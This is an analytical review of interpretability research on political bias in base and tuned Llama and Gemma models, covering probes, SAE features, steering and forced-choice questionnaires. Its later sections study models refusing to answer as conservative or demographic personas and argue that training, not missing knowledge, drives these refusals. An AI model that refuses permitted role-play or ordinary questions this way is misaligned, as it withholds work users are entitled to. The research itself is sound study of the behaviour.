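Tam trained the probe on the tuned model and then applied it to the base model. Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan. In the base model, the probe's direction might partly track something unrelated to party, which would widen the spread of scores. The Heritage Foundation prompt, for example, scored about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet. That prompt alone accounts for more than a quarter of the variance in the base model's scores, although the standard deviation would still be about 0.20 without it.

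The prompt format could also have narrowed the range of the tuned model's scores. Chat software adds markers around a user's message, so the last token before the reply is the same whatever the user wrote. If Tam recorded the tuned model's activations at that token and the base model's at the last word of the sentence, the tuned scores would be closer together partly because the tokens were identical. This would also help explain why the tuned model used so few different features. The paper doesn't specify the format or the token.

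In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of control that Tam's comparison needs, though not for politics. They found directions separately in the base and tuned versions of several models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The directions for true and false statements were very similar in the two versions, and each worked in the other version. The directions for refusing harmful requests differed. The tuned model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had limited success in the tuned model.

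A political direction could behave either way, and the base model may not have one at all. *How post training shapes legal representations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports finding constitutional-law concepts clearly in several tuned models but, among the base models, only in Qwen. Training a second probe on the base Llama's own activations would settle the question. Until then, the base model's one-sided text is better evidence of its political knowledge than its scores are.

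### The silent features and the 0.169 offset

Tam next checked the five political SAE features from the earlier study, including one for attacks on the Biden administration and one for progressive advocacy. Some of them fired in the base model, but all five were at zero on all 84 prompts in the tuned model.

This result supports Tam's case against missing knowledge, but for a reason the paper doesn't stress. Tam had found these features by running tweets through the tuned model, so the model can activate them, even though it didn't on these prompts.

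Their inactivity is a weaker explanation of the neutral text, because they were mostly inactive in the base model too. The paper gives examples for only two of the five. One fired on the Heritage Foundation prompt. The other fired on three political prompts and three others, about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The base model wrote an attack on Medicare for All when neither was active, so its partisan text must depend largely on something else.

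The tuned model's average score also needed explaining, because 0.169 is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080), yet the text was balanced. Tam split the score into the SAE's constant term, its active features and its error:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 |
| Active features | 0.041 |
| Error | 0.013 |

One feature accounted for about four-fifths of the features' combined contribution. It responds to numbered points, cited statistics and formal language, and 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam lists for it came from Republicans. The tuned model's orderly style therefore resembles a style that Republicans in Congress used more often. Tam concludes that the offset isn't a policy preference, which seems reasonable.

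Tam attributes the largest part, the constant, to the average position of congressional tweets, but this doesn't fit the other figures. The party averages were -0.086 and 0.080, so the average of all the tweets can't be 0.114. Either the SAE's constant differs from the average tweet or Tam calculated the figures on different scales. The features' total is small because about 34 features add 0.232 and about 30 subtract 0.191. Tam examined only a few of these, so some could have political content.

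### Did training cut the link to the text?

To test whether partisan features influence what the models write, Tam steered the base and tuned models on 12 prompts by adding vectors at layer 18. The vectors represented two of the policy features, three style features, and the whole partisan direction. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described their aims. Tam concludes that alignment training stops the model's internal partisan structure from influencing its text.

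The paper also reports that steering moved the partisan score equally in both models, and presents this as evidence that the tuned model's representations still respond. But the equality follows from arithmetic, as Tam notes when introducing the figures. If h is the activation, w the partisan direction and d the added vector with a length of 1, the new score is

(h + αd) · w = h · w + α(d · w).

The change, α(d · w), doesn't depend on h. It would be the same in any network, including one that knew nothing about politics.

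The generated texts are weaker evidence than the conclusion implies. In two of the three political examples Tam shows, the base model already took the side Tam steered it towards. For instance, it called abortion access a right with and without steering. Its position clearly reversed only on diversity programmes. The tuned model's text also shifted slightly, mentioning "historical and systemic barriers" when Tam steered it with the progressive feature. The paper gives no ratings for the 360 texts each model produced.

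Tam's earlier study is stronger evidence against the idea of a severed link, because pushing the same tuned model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on Medicare for All. Tam argues that training taught the model not to use the direction "under normal conditions" and that a strong enough push overcomes this, which would mean the link still exists.

The difference in strength may explain why the two studies disagree. At the highest setting in *The Neutral Mask*, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46 points and the whole direction moved it by 12.00, about eight times as far. If the base model's text changed once the score had moved by 1 point, and the tuned model's only after 3, the single feature would change only the base model's text, while the whole direction would change both. Tam tested the whole direction but shows none of the resulting text. Having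 people rate those passages without knowing which model wrote them would do much to show whether training cut the link or only weakened it.

In Tam's earlier study, the tuned model took sides even after Tam had removed the partisan direction, and it continued one opening with an opinion columnist's byline. In the later study, the unsteered model answered like an assistant. This may also be because Tam gave the model plain text to continue in the earlier study and a user's message in the later one. If so, the neutrality is part of how the model behaves as a chat assistant, and it could disappear when someone uses the model in another way.

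### The forced-choice argument

If the tuned model writes balanced text, Tam has to explain why such models usually score left of centre on questionnaires. Tam answers that a forced choice rules out balance, and that the options the model then picks may just happen to be those scored as progressive.

This is only a hypothesis, because Tam didn't give the model a questionnaire. It also doesn't explain the direction of the lean. If a model had no preference between the options, its forced answers should split about evenly on a test with balanced wording. A consistent lean under forced choice shows which side the model tends to pick when it must answer, even if it would otherwise decline to choose.

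Other evidence suggests that the format doesn't fully explain the left lean. Faulborn and colleagues still found a lean when models could give neutral replies, and IssueBench found one in ordinary writing tasks.

The lean can also appear before alignment training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested the OLMo 3 7B model at several stages of training. The base version's stances on eight policy issues already pointed the same way as those of the tuned versions, although two of the base version's stances were too weak to distinguish from no stance. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the base model's training data, and by between 4.5 and 6.3 to 1 in the two later training sets examined. These are correlations from one family of models, and the questions were again forced-choice,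 but the results make it hard to treat the lean as a side effect of teaching a model to be neutral.

### Would missing knowledge cause a refusal?

A different difficulty for Kabir's account is that a gap in knowledge should lead to poor answers, and it isn't obvious why it would lead to refusals. The conservative persona prompt lists free markets, limited government, traditional families and other values, then asks for A or B. A model that knew little about conservatism could still match the options to the list, or guess. It would refuse only if it had been trained to refuse in such cases. Kabir partly accepts this, and describes the altered Gemma model's refusals as a fallback on its general safety training. So the disagreement is about whether a lack of knowledge or the topic itself triggers a trained response.

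Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a fair amount of knowledge about political differences. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* gave models a Swiss politician's answers to 60 questions and had them predict the politician's answer to another. The tuned Llama was right 87.7% of the time about a free-market statement and 91.3% about redistribution, compared with 62.0% and 52.3% for always giving the more common answer. Tuning also made the model's predictions vary more between politicians and questions, so tuning doesn't compress political differences in every task.

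On whether a parent should stay at home with young children, however, the model scored 70.1%, exactly what it would have got by giving every politician the same answer. Kabir's Llama refused most often on such social topics, so a gap in knowledge about them remains possible. But the 70B version got the same score, and both versions answered despite the apparent gap.

### What each account predicts

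| | If missing knowledge causes refusals | If training causes refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | The base version should also struggle to write conservative text | The base version should write it readily |
| Other families | More capable models should generally refuse less | Refusals should vary with the developer and the release |
| Non-political personas | Models should refuse the personas they know least about | Models should refuse the personas that training marks as sensitive |

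The evidence on base models favours training over missing knowledge as the explanation for refusals and neutral answers. The base Llama produced an attack on Medicare for All without being instructed to, and other researchers found it no harder to steer towards right-wing text than the base Gemma. These outputs suggest that Llama had enough knowledge of conservatism to choose between two options, although a few fluent sentences don't prove a deep understanding of it.

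*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on other model families and personas. It asked 16 tuned models to perform three tasks as people of different races, religions, genders and disabilities. The table shows how often some of the models refused to rate how offensive a text was.

| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% |
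| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.8% |

Llama 3.2 1B has far fewer parameters than Llama 2 13B and almost certainly knows less, yet it hardly ever refused. Meta changed its training between these releases, which is a much more natural explanation than missing knowledge. Gemma 2 9B refused about twice as often as Llama 3.1 8B, the reverse of their order in Kabir's political tests. This reversal doesn't refute Kabir's claim, which concerns political features, but it does show that a high refusal rate isn't a general sign of a poorly informed model.

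The pattern across personas also fits training better than missing knowledge. Averaged over models and tasks, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found refusal rates of 14.7% for a Black persona and 12.3% for a white one, but only 4.3% for "a man". Models are unlikely to have read too little about white people to imitate one. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that models refused fascism more than any other ideology, at 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for nationalism. The political figure they refused most was Adolf Hitler, about whom they have presumably read a great deal. The same study found that personas with similar meanings could have quite different refusal rates, so models are uneven in applying whatever they learn about when to refuse.

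Researchers could test this more directly by removing the refusal direction, which Du and colleagues studied, from the tuned Llama and repeating Kabir's questions with the conservative persona. If the model then gave sensible conservative answers on the topics it used to refuse, it already had the knowledge. If it gave liberal or random answers, Kabir's explanation would look much stronger. Swapping the order of the options would show whether the model was guessing.

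### How to score a refusal

A study has to decide how to treat refusals, whatever causes them, and the choice can change its result. Suppose a study asks a model with a conservative persona 100 questions. The model gives 40 conservative answers, scored +1, and 20 liberal ones, scored -1, and refuses the other 40.

| Treatment of refusals | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Missing data | +0.33 |
| Middle position, scored 0 | +0.20 |
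| Separate outcome | +0.33 on the questions answered, with 40% refused |

Treating refusals as missing data is safe only if the model would have answered the refused questions much as it answered the rest. This assumption is doubtful for Llama because its refusals were concentrated on social issues. Its score would be -0.20 if all 40 missing answers were liberal and +0.60 if all were conservative, and reporting both limits shows how much the score depends on the assumption.

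A more complicated statistical model can hide the problem. Kabir recorded refusals as "null" and states that the ideal-point method can model Llama's selective refusals, but the formula in the paper's appendix covers only yes and no votes and has no term for the chance of refusing. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues averaged only over the statements that a model answered. Their weakest result was for Pythia, an older base model that gave many invalid answers.

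Scoring a refusal as zero counts it as a centrist answer. But someone who declines to discuss tax may hold any position on it or none, unlike someone who wants a moderate tax rise. The same problem applies to the balanced replies in Tam's study, which set out both sides. They are evidence that the model avoids taking a side in that format, so averaging them with answers that support a compromise would be misleading.

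For most purposes, studies should count refusals as a separate outcome and report them by topic and persona, alongside the score for the questions the model answered. Balanced replies and unusable replies each need a separate category too. A study of whether a model follows instructions can reasonably count a refusal as a failure, but the result measures compliance rather than political position.

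Refusals can also be misidentified. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues searched for typical openings such as "I cannot", but their list included "no,", which can also begin an ordinary answer. They found that models refused more when the prompt left them free to explain themselves. Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate reached 39.7% in that format, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing the response format.

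Some apparent refusals are part of the role a model is playing. In one reply that *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* (2024) counts as a refusal, a model playing a persona said it didn't know much about "fancy stuff like traditions". The model had accepted the persona and was following its instructions by portraying someone ignorant. A keyword search would put that reply in the same category as a statement that an AI has no personal opinions, in which the model declines to follow its instructions.
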